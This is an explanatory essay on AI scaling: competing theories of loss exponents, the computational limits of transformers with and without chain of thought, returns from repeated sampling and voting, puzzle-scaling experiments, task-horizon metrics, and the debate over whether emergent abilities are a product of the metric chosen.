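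None of the theories proves that every learning method is limited to the present exponents. Cagnetta and colleagues note that on artificial data with a nested structure, *convolutional networks*, which apply the same operation at every position, can learn from less data than their theory implies. Liu and Gore cite preliminary evidence that other sets of exponents exist. Changing the training method may even be enough to raise an exponent. Barkeshli and colleagues found an exponent for parameters of about 0.5 with a method that adjusts the starting values and step sizes to the network's width, compared with 0.35 under the standard method. They call this result preliminary, and the two sets of experiments also differed in context length and batch size.

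### Experiments that could separate the theories

The clearest test would be to change the data while keeping the network and training fixed. Barkeshli and colleagues did part of this using simplified versions of language. The average exponent for parameters was 0.98 when each token depended only on the previous one, 0.55 for text from a one-layer transformer and 0.50 for text from a two-layer transformer. The exponent for data changed much less, with values of 0.55, 0.47 and 0.46 in the same three cases.

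These results favour the data-based theories of parameter scaling, but they don't refute Liu and Gore. Their argument about softmax applies when the next token is fairly predictable, and the simplest text was much less predictable than real language (an estimated entropy of 5.4, compared with 3.2). A better experiment would use several sets of text that have the same entropy but whose correlations decay at different rates. Cagnetta and colleagues' formula predicts a different exponent for each set, whereas Liu and Gore's predicts 1/3 for all of them.

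The theories also disagree about the effect of repeating training text. In Cagnetta and colleagues' theory, a model can't detect distant correlations until it has enough distinct text to distinguish them from noise, and rereading the same text doesn't reduce that noise. Liu and Gore expect more training steps to keep lowering the loss, even on repeated text, if the dataset is already large and varied enough. Researchers could test this by training the same model for the same number of steps on datasets of different sizes and checking whether the loss depends on the number of steps or the amount of distinct text.

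The two theories could also describe different stages of training. Liu and Gore suggest that the exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 apply early on, when predictions are spread over many tokens, and that 1/3 applies later, when predictions are more certain. To test this, researchers would need to train models on TinyStories or WikiText for much longer, with enough context and the same treatment of the floor throughout. A gradual change from one slope to the other would support each theory for its own stage of training. If the slope on TinyStories stayed near 0.185 even after predictions became more certain, that would be evidence against the universal theory.

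Researchers still need to test whether superposition causes the scaling in real language models. They could vary how much the vectors overlap, as Liu and colleagues did in their simple network, and measure how the loss then changes with width. If superposition is the cause, reducing it should make the exponent depend on word frequencies again. Researchers could also compare networks with the same number of parameters but different shapes, because the universal formula treats width and depth separately, while the simplest dimension theory depends only on the number of parameters. The shapes would have to be extreme, since Liu and Gore estimate that width can vary from about 20 to 180 times the number of layers while the loss rises by less than 5 per cent of its reducible part.

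## Whether more computation at answering time changes the returns

Scaling laws for the loss describe how well a model predicts each token in one pass through its network. A model can also use more computation when answering a question, either by writing a *chain of thought* (intermediate text that it reads back before answering) or by attempting the problem many times. Complexity theory applies more directly to this computation than to training, because a trained transformer has a known design, and theorists can study which problems a machine of that design can solve.

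### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A transformer sends its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes every position at once, so a longer input adds parallel work but no sequential steps. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) points out that information can travel at most L steps in one pass through a network with L layers.

Theorists compare a transformer that answers immediately with a circuit made of *threshold gates*, each of which outputs a 1 if enough of its inputs are 1s. TC0 is the class of problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed depth and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with input length. Multiplication and parity are in TC0. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) reviews proofs that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC0 if the precision of its numbers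 grows at most logarithmically with input length. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all later results agree.

Tracking the cups in a five-cup shell game is thought to lie outside TC0. Each move rearranges the cups in some way, and the player must say where they are after n moves. A parallel computer can combine neighbouring moves in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes 10 rounds for 1,000 moves and 20 for a million, so the depth grows with n. Most theorists believe that no fixed depth is enough, which follows from the conjecture that TC0 is smaller than a class called NC1. If they are right, a transformer with any given number of layers must fail at some length, whatever its parameters.

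Making the network wider doesn't help unless its width grows faster than any polynomial in the input length. But these results concern inputs of unlimited length, so we can't use them to calculate how many moves a particular model can follow.

### What a chain of thought adds

When a model writes a token and reads it back, each pass can start from the result of the last one. In the shell game, the model can write down the arrangement after every move, so each pass has to apply only one move. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out which problems a transformer can solve when it writes different numbers of intermediate tokens for an input of length n.

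| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC0 |
| About log n | At most the problems that an ordinary computer can solve with a working memory of about log n bits |
| About n | Every problem that takes one reading of the input and a fixed amount of memory, such as the shell game |
| About n² | Whether a route leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links |
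| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simplified computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape. Each token records one step of the machine, and on later passes the transformer uses these records to work out what is now on the tape. A computation of t steps therefore takes t tokens. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) similarly proves that a transformer can reproduce a circuit of T gates with a chain of T tokens.

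The gain requires many passes because each pass adds only a fixed amount of sequential computation. If the steps of a solution depend on one another, the number of passes has to grow with the number of steps. Merrill and Sabharwal also prove a limit on what a chain of t tokens can compute. Leaving out logarithmic factors, a Turing machine can reproduce the chain in about t² + n² steps, where n is the length of the input. So if a problem needs n⁶ steps, the chain must have at least about n³ tokens, and their construction uses n⁶. For an input of length 100, the shortest sufficient chain therefore has between about a million and a trillion tokens.

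A chain of thought therefore doesn't make a hard problem easier. If every method of solving the problem takes exponential time, the chain must be exponentially long too. Even for problems in P, Merrill and Sabharwal think that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of passes is probably intractable in practice.

The positive results also depend on some idealised assumptions. Each part of the attention mechanism, which lets the model look back at earlier tokens, must give equal weight to the positions it selects and none to the rest. Attention must also exclude the current position, and the network must use a slightly generalised form of normalisation, a step that rescales its internal numbers. The limits hold without these assumptions.

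A bigger gap between the theorem and real models is that the theorem shows only that suitable parameters exist, and training may not find them. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies a task of following links from one point to the next, which a single-layer transformer can do if it writes out the steps. Rewarding correct answers leads the model to this method only with the right training data. *Ceiling of a Task* reports experiments on problems like the shell game, in which small transformers reached perfect accuracy at every input length with a chain of thought and fell to chance when the researchers erased it.

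### How short the chain can be

A real model may need a chain of thought even for a problem in TC0. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, note that transformers seem to need one for parity and multiplication. They studied an idealised transformer in which each attention head looks at a single earlier position. For parity, multiplication and finding a median, the chain must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input. To decide whether a route connects two points in a loop-free network of one-way links, it must grow at least in proportion to the number of links times the logarithm of the number of points. With 1,000 points and 5,000 links, that is about 50,000 tokens, ignoring constant factors. The best known methods use chains within a logarithmic factor of these bounds.

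*Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) observes that researchers have proved few bounds of this kind. For most problems outside TC0, they know only that the chain must grow faster than log n, which doesn't rule out chains much shorter than n. The paper also cites evidence that longer chains are associated with lower accuracy on mathematical and scientific questions, though this may only be because models write more on problems that are hard for them.

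Where the chain's length grows in proportion to n, the returns are proportional to the number of tokens. But compute can grow faster than the number of tokens, because the model attends to all the earlier tokens when it produces each new one. By the formula in *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), a model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096 uses as much computation to attend to earlier tokens as it does for everything else once the text reaches about 30,000 tokens. For much longer chains, total computation grows nearly as the square of the length.

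### Many attempts at the same problem

Separate attempts avoid this growing cost because each one starts afresh. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The chance of failure falls exponentially with k, which would be an excellent return, but the problems on a test vary widely in difficulty. The table compares four problems whose success rates differ by factors of ten.

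| Attempts | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 3% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 19% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 91% |

In the middle of the table, each tenfold increase in attempts adds roughly 25 points to the average, so the returns on the whole test are logarithmic even though the returns on each problem are exponential.

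Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed the formula for individual problems with data from the Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems. The average over the problems instead followed a power law. They proved that this happens when the share of problems with a success rate below p shrinks in proportion to pᵇ as p approaches zero, where b is a positive constant. After k attempts, the unsolved problems are mostly those with a success rate below about 1/k, and their share is proportional to k^(−b). If b is 0.3, halving the share of unsolved problems takes about ten times as many attempts. Under mild conditions, a power law in the average also implies a tail of very hard problems. Returns are much better without that tail. If every problem has a success rate of at least 1 per cent, 500 attempts solve more than 99 per cent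 of them.

Brown and colleagues measured the gains from repeated attempts on five sets of problems. The open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 per cent of a set of real software faults with one attempt and 56 per cent with 250. The best system at the time solved 43 per cent with one attempt. With five attempts, the DeepSeek model also solved more of the faults than GPT-4o did with one, at less than a third of the price. The smallest models gained most in relative terms. Pythia-160M solved 0.27 per cent of mathematics problems with one attempt and 57 per cent with 10,000, though some of those successes may be lucky guesses at a short answer. None of the Pythia models solved any competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts.

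These figures count a problem as solved if any attempt is right, which is useful only if something can identify the right one. Software tests and proof checkers can often do this. For the mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues tried majority voting and *reward models*, networks trained to judge answers. As the number of attempts rose from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9 to 98.4 per cent for one version of Llama 3, but the share solved by the best selection method rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent. More votes make it clearer which answer is most common, but for most of the remaining problems that answer was wrong.

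Repeated attempts also can't replace a chain of thought when its steps depend on one another. *Let Me Think!* (2025) argues that one long chain can be worth exponentially many short ones. Suppose a task requires 20 decisions in sequence, each between two options, and one wrong choice ruins the result. A model that works through them one at a time needs 20 steps, but one that guesses the whole sequence succeeds about once in a million attempts.

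### Logarithmic returns in OpenAI's reasoning models

o1 was OpenAI's first model trained to write long chains of thought. It learned this through *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the model attempts problems and training makes the reasoning that led to right answers more likely. The chart of o1's scores in competition mathematics, which Forethought reads as showing logarithmic returns, has one panel for compute at answering time and another for compute in training.

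Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, another essay by Ord, argues that o1's curve is hard to distinguish from that of brute force, because repeated attempts also give a nearly straight line on a log axis. This is right, but the line isn't evidence for brute force either, because it would also appear if the model solved every problem efficiently and the lengths of the chains of thought required were spread evenly on a log scale.

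The two panels have different slopes. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that matching the gain from 100 times more compute at answering time typically takes 10,000 times more RL compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives the figures behind this estimate in its reply to Ord, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). A hundredfold increase in compute raised accuracy from about 20 to 80 per cent in the panel for answering time, but only from about 33 to 66 per cent in the panel for training. Ord treats the training slope as half the answering-time slope. Using the figures directly gives about 4,300 times instead of 10,000, which hardly changes the argument.

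Ord concludes that developers could increase RL compute so quickly only because they started from a very low base, and that further increases will soon be impractical. Most later gains from RL would then require longer chains of thought. Developers can spread the cost of training over all their users, but they pay for a longer chain with every answer.

Epoch AI agrees that RL helps largely by letting models make productive use of longer outputs and doesn't seem to fit more steps into a single pass, which is what one would expect of a network with fixed depth. But it considers the 10,000-fold estimate weak because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, the slopes are based on a handful of points, and at much smaller scales a newer RL method improved more than twice as fast with compute as a standard one. Epoch AI also points out that RL has enabled models to do tasks they couldn't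 do before with any amount of compute at answering time, so the gains on those tasks can't be converted into an equivalent amount of that compute.

### How long the extra cost lasts

Epoch AI's main objection is that the price of any given level of performance falls quickly. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens for the same score. Allowing for GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the price of a given level of performance generally falls five- to tenfold each year, as smaller models catch up with larger ones, models learn to reason more concisely and hardware improves.

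When performance rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, a steady percentage fall in price brings a steady gain in performance on a fixed budget. If ten times the compute adds 30 points to a score, and the price of reaching any given score falls tenfold a year, then a user with a fixed budget gains 30 points a year until the score nears its maximum. Ten times the compute still adds only 30 points, so the yearly gains last only as long as prices keep falling. Epoch AI expects that models below some size will be too small for general use, and warns that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small models trained to imitate large ones.

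A rise in the compute used per task can reflect larger tasks rather than poor returns. Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, separates using more compute on the same task from taking on larger tasks. A job with ten times as many dependent steps should need about ten times as many tokens, which is a proportional return. People also charge more for longer jobs, so Greenblatt compares the cost of the compute with the cost of having a person do the same work.

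### Puzzles of increasing size

Researchers can make a puzzle larger without changing its rules. In *ZebraLogic*, Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025) generated 1,000 logic puzzles in which a model has to work out from clues who lives in which house, what they drink and so on. A puzzle with N houses and M attributes has (N!)ᴹ ways to fill in the grid, from 4 for the smallest puzzles to about 10¹⁷ for the largest.

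Accuracy fell sharply as the puzzles got larger. The largest Llama 3.1 model solved 22.5 per cent of puzzles with between a thousand and a million possible arrangements, 1.5 per cent of those with between a million and 10¹⁰, and none beyond that. Accuracy still declined when a puzzle counted as solved if any of 128 attempts was right. Longer chains of thought helped more. The o1 models wrote nearly ten times as many tokens as the others, and the full version solved 81.0 per cent of all the puzzles, compared with 36.2 per cent for the best model not trained to reason at length. An early version of o1 solved only 17.0 per cent of the largest puzzles.

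Zebra puzzles are NP-complete in general, and Lin and colleagues suggest that the tokens needed may grow exponentially with size, but exponential growth isn't needed to explain their data. Most models struggled on puzzles where Z3, a general-purpose logic solver, hit more than 20 contradictions before finding the answer. Backtracking a few dozen times is far less work than trying ten million arrangements, so the models were failing on puzzles that a good method solves quickly.

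*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, found a more abrupt decline. One of its four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its chain of thought switched on, was almost perfect with 5 disks (31 moves) but began to fail at 8 (255 moves). Near the difficulty at which their accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models in the study wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had not reached their token limit. Putting the algorithm in the prompt did not help.

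A collapse like this can happen without any sudden change in the model. If a model gets each move right 99 per cent of the time, it has a 73 per cent chance of completing 31 moves without a mistake, an 8 per cent chance of completing 255, and about a 3 in 100,000 chance of completing the 1,023 needed for 10 disks. A constant error rate can't be the whole explanation, though, because Claude sometimes made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with 10.

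*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, raises three objections. The first is that the models had limited space for their output. This explains only part of the Tower of Hanoi result, because at ten tokens a move, 13 disks would exceed the limit of 64,000 tokens, but 8 disks would take fewer than 3,000. The second is that some of the puzzles had no solution, which is decisive where it applies. In one puzzle, pairs of people must cross a river in a boat that holds three, which is impossible with six or more pairs. The third is that a solution's length is a poor guide to its difficulty. This fits the Apple data well, since Claude failed a river crossing of 11 moves but could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi.

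The models in both experiments date from 2024 and early 2025. Their scores show how performance declined with puzzle size in that generation, but don't show that the models of 2026 would fail at any particular size.

### A million steps without an error

If errors on individual steps cause the failures, correcting them should allow much longer solutions. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested this on the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a long chain of thought. In each call, they gave the model the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and requested only the next move and the resulting position. The system sampled answers for each move until one was three votes ahead of any other, and it completed the puzzle without a mistake.

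The mathematics of this voting rule is simple. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, independently of the others, and all the wrong votes agree with one another, which is the worst case. Voting stops when one answer leads by k. Whenever the right answer wins, it has received exactly k more votes than the wrong one. Swapping all the right and wrong votes gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, and this sequence is less likely by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ. The chance that the right answer wins is therefore

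1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If 1 per cent of votes are wrong, the odds are 99 to 1 for a single vote and 99³ to 1 for a lead of three, which leaves about one error in 970,000 steps. A lead of four leaves about one in 96 million. Over the whole puzzle, a lead of three would give a 34 per cent chance of no errors and a lead of four a 99 per cent chance. The extra vote increases the cost by only a third. (A lead of three was enough for Meyerson and colleagues because their model's error rate was well below 1 per cent.)

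The next table gives the lead needed for a 95 per cent chance of finishing without an error, again with 1 per cent of votes wrong.

| Steps in the task | Lead required | Votes needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | About 3,000 |
| 1 million | 4 | About 4 million |
| 1 billion | 6 | About 6 billion |
| 1 trillion | 7 | About 7 trillion |

The lead grows only as the logarithm of the number of steps, s, so the total computation grows as s ln s. The returns are therefore very nearly proportional when measured in steps, but logarithmic when measured in the number of disks in the puzzle, because each additional disk doubles the number of moves.

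The low cost depends on dividing the work into small steps. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves, two answers would rarely agree on all of them, and by Meyerson and colleagues' formula the cost would be more than 20,000 times higher at the same error rate.

### Errors that voting cannot remove

Voting works only on steps that the model usually gets right. With a million steps and 40 per cent of votes wrong, the required lead is 42 votes, and each step takes about 210 votes. If more than half the votes go to the same wrong answer, additional votes make that answer more likely to win. Repeated attempts with a reliable checker don't have this weakness, because one right answer is enough, even if right answers are rare.

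The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but the model may keep making the same mistake on a particular step. Suppose that on just one step in a million, the model chooses the same wrong move 60 per cent of the time. With a lead of three, the right move wins the vote on that step only 23 per cent of the time, and with a lead of ten less than 2 per cent, so the whole task will probably fail even if the average error rate is tiny. In a trial on 10,000 steps, Meyerson and colleagues found no step that the model got wrong in both of two runs. But on the full puzzle, more steps had two wrong answers in a row than chance would explain, and one step took 18 rounds of voting. The error rate rose from around 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10 when an answer ran past 700 tokens, so the system discarded long or badly formatted answers and asked again, which reduced the number of repeated errors.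 Rewording the question for each vote might reduce it further, but a model that has learned something false may give the same wrong answer to every version.

Many tasks also don't divide into steps as neatly as the Tower of Hanoi. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy themselves, and each step had one right answer that depended only on a short description of the current position. Someone designing an experiment or looking for a proof doesn't know the steps in advance, and two good proposals for the next step may differ, which makes votes hard to count. Meyerson and colleagues have tried a more general version on the multiplication of large numbers, in which models also propose and vote on ways to divide the problem. They call the results promising but preliminary, and say it is an open question which important problems can't be divided this way, or have no division that anyone could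 feasibly find.

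## How the choice of capability measure changes the shape of the curve

Claims about AI progress depend on the unit chosen, just as the returns in the Tower of Hanoi depend on whether we count moves or disks. Two forecasters can both be right if one describes a year's progress as a modest rise in an index of test scores and the other describes it as an eightfold increase in the length of the tasks that models can finish.

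### Intelligence as a logarithm

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence is approximately the logarithm of what goes into building and using it, mainly data and the compute for training and for answering. He also claimed that the social and economic value of steadily rising intelligence is "super-exponential", and saw no reason for exponential growth in investment to stop soon.

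Under the table's assumption, each tenfold increase in resources adds one point of intelligence. Whether these claims imply good or bad returns depends on how much each extra point is worth.

| Resources | Intelligence | Value if each point triples it | Value if each point multiplies it by 10 | Value if each point multiplies it by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
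| 100 | 2 | 9 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 27 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The returns in intelligence are logarithmic in every case. The returns in value are worse than proportional if each point of intelligence triples the value, proportional if it multiplies it by 10, and accelerating if it multiplies it by 100. "Super-exponential" would mean that the multiplier keeps growing. Altman doesn't define a unit of intelligence or give measurements of its value, and OpenAI depends on the investment that his claim would justify.

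An argument published online in 2026 uses test scores to derive a logarithmic relation between capability and effective compute, a measure that includes the savings from better methods. Plotted against the logarithm of effective compute, scores on a typical benchmark follow a roughly symmetrical S-shaped curve, starting low and levelling off near the maximum. The climb from 10 to 90 per cent takes about one tenfold increase in effective compute on average. Psychologists use similar curves for the questions in IQ tests, where the same climb takes about 50 IQ points. Matching the two widths gives about 50 IQ points for each tenfold increase, with a plausible range of 25 to 100. At 50 points each, going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 would take 18 tenfold increases.

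A commenter objected that test design produces this S shape. Nobody releases a test that models already pass, designers choose questions hard enough to last for a while, and scores must flatten as they approach the maximum. The curves would therefore look much the same however fast AI was improving. A defender of the argument can reply that the evidence is the similar widths of the curves on a log axis, rather than their shape. This reply only slightly strengthens the argument, because designers influence the width too. The more the questions vary in difficulty, the longer the climb.

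The same curve can show logarithmic returns in ability points and accelerating returns in the odds of success. Raising the success rate from 10 to 90 per cent multiplies the odds by 81, from 1:9 to 9:1. If that takes ten times the compute, the odds grow nearly as the square of compute.

### The length of tasks a model can finish

Another way to measure capability is by how long a task a model can complete. Suppose a model makes a mistake on each step with probability e, independently of the other steps, and one mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing n steps is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this equal to one half gives the model's 50 per cent *horizon*:

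n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e) ≈ 0.69/e

Halving the error rate therefore doubles the horizon.

| Accuracy per step | Gain in accuracy | 50 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | | 7 steps |
| 95% | 5 points | 14 steps |
| 97.5% | 2.5 points | 27 steps |
| 98.75% | 1.25 points | 55 steps |
| 99.375% | 0.625 points | 111 steps |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests of short questions can make progress seem to slow when it hasn't. In the table, each gain in accuracy is half the size of the last, yet the horizon keeps doubling. If people pay for AI systems according to the length of the jobs they can do, the horizon may be the better guide to economic value.

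Even with this formula, the horizon grows slowly with compute if the error per step falls slowly. If the error per step falls as compute to the power −α, the horizon grows as compute to the power α. In the corrected Chinchilla fit, reducible loss falls as compute to the power −0.178. If errors per step fell at the same rate, ten times the compute would make the horizon only 1.5 times as long. The horizon would grow in proportion to compute only if α were 1.

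Sinha and colleagues also measured horizons directly, on a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models were from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, had 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, and had to answer without a chain of thought.

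All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best had less than a 50 per cent chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models lasted considerably longer, and the gains from size did not seem to diminish. With at most four sizes in each family, Sinha and colleagues did not try to fit a scaling law.

The experiment also showed that the formula is wrong to assume a constant error rate. A constant rate would have to be about 5 per cent to produce a horizon of 15 turns, which doesn't fit with near-perfect accuracy at the start. To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. Accuracy was lower after 100 turns of correct answers than at the start, so length alone reduced it, and it was lower still when the earlier answers contained mistakes. Models with more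 than 200 billion parameters lost almost no accuracy after a long correct history, but mistakes in the history still made them less accurate. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier mistakes *self-conditioning*, and suggest that it happens because models learn to continue a text in the same way as it has gone so far.

Qwen3 models that wrote a chain of thought did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing the history helped the other models. This may partly explain why the million-step Tower of Hanoi system worked, since its calls left out most of the history.

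Chains of thought made an even larger difference when the models had to add many numbers in a single turn. Without one, models as large as DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could not reliably add more than six numbers. With one, GPT-5 added 2,176 with at least 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These three models were all released in 2025 and probably had similar accuracy on short sums. Horizons could be shorter on real jobs, which involve more kinds of error, or longer, because real jobs often let a model notice and correct a mistake.

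### Two trends from the same years

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures horizons in time instead of steps. It records how long skilled people take to do tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds on half of its attempts. When Sinha and colleagues wrote, this *time horizon* had been doubling about every seven months. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI developer Anthropic both estimated the doubling time at about four months, which is an eightfold increase each year.

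Progress looks much less dramatic on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks using S-shaped curves like those for IQ questions. The index has been rising by about 14 to 15 points a year. At these rates, it rises about 5 points each time the time horizon doubles. The index behaves roughly like the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line on the index and an exponential curve on the time horizon can describe the same progress.

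To express either trend as a return to compute, we need to know how fast compute has grown. A common estimate is that training compute has grown about fivefold a year, slightly more than the fourfold growth that Forethought cites. If compute caused all the progress, a tenfold increase would add about 21 points to the index and make the time horizon about 20 times as long. Returns would then be logarithmic when measured by the index but more than proportional when measured by the time horizon.

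But some of the progress came from better training methods and data rather than more compute. Forethought cites an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. At that rate, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, compared with fivefold for compute alone.

| What explains the progress | Growth in a year | Index points from a tenfold increase | Time horizon after a tenfold increase |
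|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute alone | 5 times | About 21 | About 20 times as long |
| Training compute and better methods | 15 times | About 12 | About 6 times as long |

Accounting for better methods changes the returns for the time horizon from better than proportional to worse than proportional, even though the data on what models can do are the same. Even the second row attributes too much to training compute and efficiency, because developers also added reinforcement learning and longer chains of thought. On the corrected Chinchilla fit, fifteen times the effective compute lowers the reducible loss by about 38 per cent. If errors per step fell by the same proportion, the horizon would grow by a factor of 1.6 in a year, not eight. Most of the growth therefore probably comes from changes that the loss on ordinary text doesn't measure, such as learning to check and correct work.

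Both inputs to this calculation are also least certain for the newest models. Developers have not published the training compute of the leading closed models of 2026, so outsiders can't confirm that the fivefold growth has continued. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and at least one model had reached that level by the spring of 2026. A test with too few tasks of that length can't accurately show where a model starts to fail.

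### Whether the metric produces sudden gains

The choice of measure can also make gradual progress look sudden. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so extrapolating from the smaller models would fail to predict it. On many benchmarks, scores stayed close to chance over a wide range of compute and then rose sharply.

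Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that researchers' choice of metric causes most of these jumps. When models added two four-digit numbers, for example, the share of exactly correct answers rose abruptly, but the number of edits needed to correct the answer fell gradually. The two measures differ because an answer is exactly correct only if every digit is right. If an answer has five digits and the model gets each one right independently, raising the accuracy per digit from 50 to 70 to 90 per cent raises the share of correct answers from 3 to 17 to 59 per cent.

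According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, nobody had claimed that vision models had emergent abilities, but Schaeffer and his colleagues deliberately produced an apparent jump in one model's ability by scoring it with the kind of harsh metric that language researchers use.

Boaz Barak, one of the researchers behind the parity experiments, accepted much of this in Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), but denied that all emergent abilities are illusions. He compared a model to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jumps get steadily higher, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises suddenly. Success on many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, is similarly all-or-nothing, because one wrong step can ruin the result. A gradual measure would make success easier to predict, but we often don't know how to divide a task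 into measurable parts until someone has solved it. Barak concluded that even if we could forecast a model's loss perfectly, we might not know which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the compute could not.

*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) reports that, across 19 models, scores on a set of multi-step questions stayed near zero up to about 2 × 10²⁵ operations of training compute and then rose sharply. A trend fitted to the weaker models correctly predicted the accuracy of the five best models on every intermediate step, but not on the last step of one question type, which was a simple division. The likely explanation is that errors accumulate over the steps. Someone who measured the steps separately could have predicted the improvement, but a user who needed the final answer would still have seen a jump.

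Some jumps remain even with gradual measures. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a finding by Du and colleagues that certain abilities appear only once the training loss falls below a threshold, even when measured with continuous metrics. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares networks trained to add numbers from different random starting points. It scores each network by its highest loss on any single token of the correct answer, which changes continuously with the network's predictions. The results still form two clusters, so two training runs with the same resources can end with quite different abilities. Scoring only the worst token is strict, but the clusters can't come from rounding scores to right or wrong, because this measure doesn't round.

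The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others. We would expect this from the theory of parity, where the loss itself stays flat and then falls. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo therefore showed that a jump in a score is weak evidence of a jump in the model, but they did not show that models never change suddenly.

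The dispute affects the two scaling hypotheses differently. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that the weak hypothesis, about the loss, is easy to test but uninteresting unless a lower loss brings greater ability. They consider the strong hypothesis, about new abilities, more important but unfalsifiable in its present form because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. To make it testable, a proponent would have to name an ability, a metric and a level of compute in advance.

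### How well loss predicts task scores

Such a prediction needs a reliable link between the loss and performance on particular tasks. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) identifies where this link weakens for multiple-choice tests. Scoring a question starts with the probability that the model gives to the right answer among everything it could write. This is then compared with the probabilities of the other options offered, and the final score records whether the right answer was the most probable option.

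On a set of science questions called ARC Challenge, the logarithm of the probability assigned to the right answer had a correlation with training compute above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of questions. When that probability was compared with those of the other options, this was true of only about 40 per cent, and marking answers right or wrong weakened the relationship further. Forecasting these scores is harder because it requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one. If a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 1 to 4 per cent but that of a wrong answer from 0.5 to 5 per cent, it now gets the question wrong, even though it has become better at predicting the right answer. A continuous score that includes the wrong options does little to solve this problem.

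Many tasks don't follow a simple trend. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores on only 18 of them (39 per cent) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the rest, scores jumped, fell, changed direction, varied erratically or showed no trend.

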